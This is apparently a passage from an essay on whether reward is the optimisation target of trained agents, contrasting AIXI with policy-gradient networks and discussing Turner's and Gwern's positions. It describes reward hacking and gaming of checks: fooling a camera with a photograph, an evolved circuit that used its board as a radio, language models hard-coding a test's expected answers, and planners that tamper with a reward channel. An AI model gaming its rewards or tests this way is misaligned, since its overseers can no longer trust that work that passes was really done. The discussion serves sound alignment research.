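The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more probable, and α sets the size of the step. A high reward therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat what it has just done. The agent doesn't need to predict the reward, or even to represent it.

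In the camera example, AIXI can calculate that showing the camera a photograph is more reliable than making a diamond, even if it has never tried using a photograph. By contrast, suppose a network starts out using a photograph once in a million attempts, and its training lasts a thousand attempts. The chance that it ever tries the photograph is about 0.1%. If it doesn't, training strengthens only the habits that lead to making diamonds.

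This depends on what happens during training. If the network finds the photograph early, the same formula strengthens that habit too. Soares describes a case of this kind, in which an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillating circuit produced one that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The circuit scored well without doing the intended job, although nothing in it represented a score. Turner has since drawn the same distinction for language models. They often find unintended solutions, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program, but he considers this different from seeking reward for its own sake.

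The best reply to Turner is that his argument covers only some methods. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern answered that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. One example is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching possible continuations for those most likely to win. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his essay to model-free policy gradients, a family that includes REINFORCE. Those who side with Gwern consider such methods a fallback for when nothing smarter is available. They expect the most capable systems to plan with a model of the world, as people do for important decisions, and AIXI is the extreme case of such a planner.

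AlphaZero doesn't have AIXI's problem. Its programmers wrote in the rules of the game, so they could define its goal in terms of board positions they understand, and its model contains no reward channel to tamper with. The critics' argument would fully apply to a planner that learned its own model of the world, including the equipment that delivers its reward.

If Turner is right about trained agents, they may have goals about the world behind their percepts, which AIXI can't have. But their designers wouldn't have written those goals, which would be defined in whatever concepts the network had formed. A network trained on the camera example might value diamonds, glittering stones or images of either, because all of them occurred with the same rewards.
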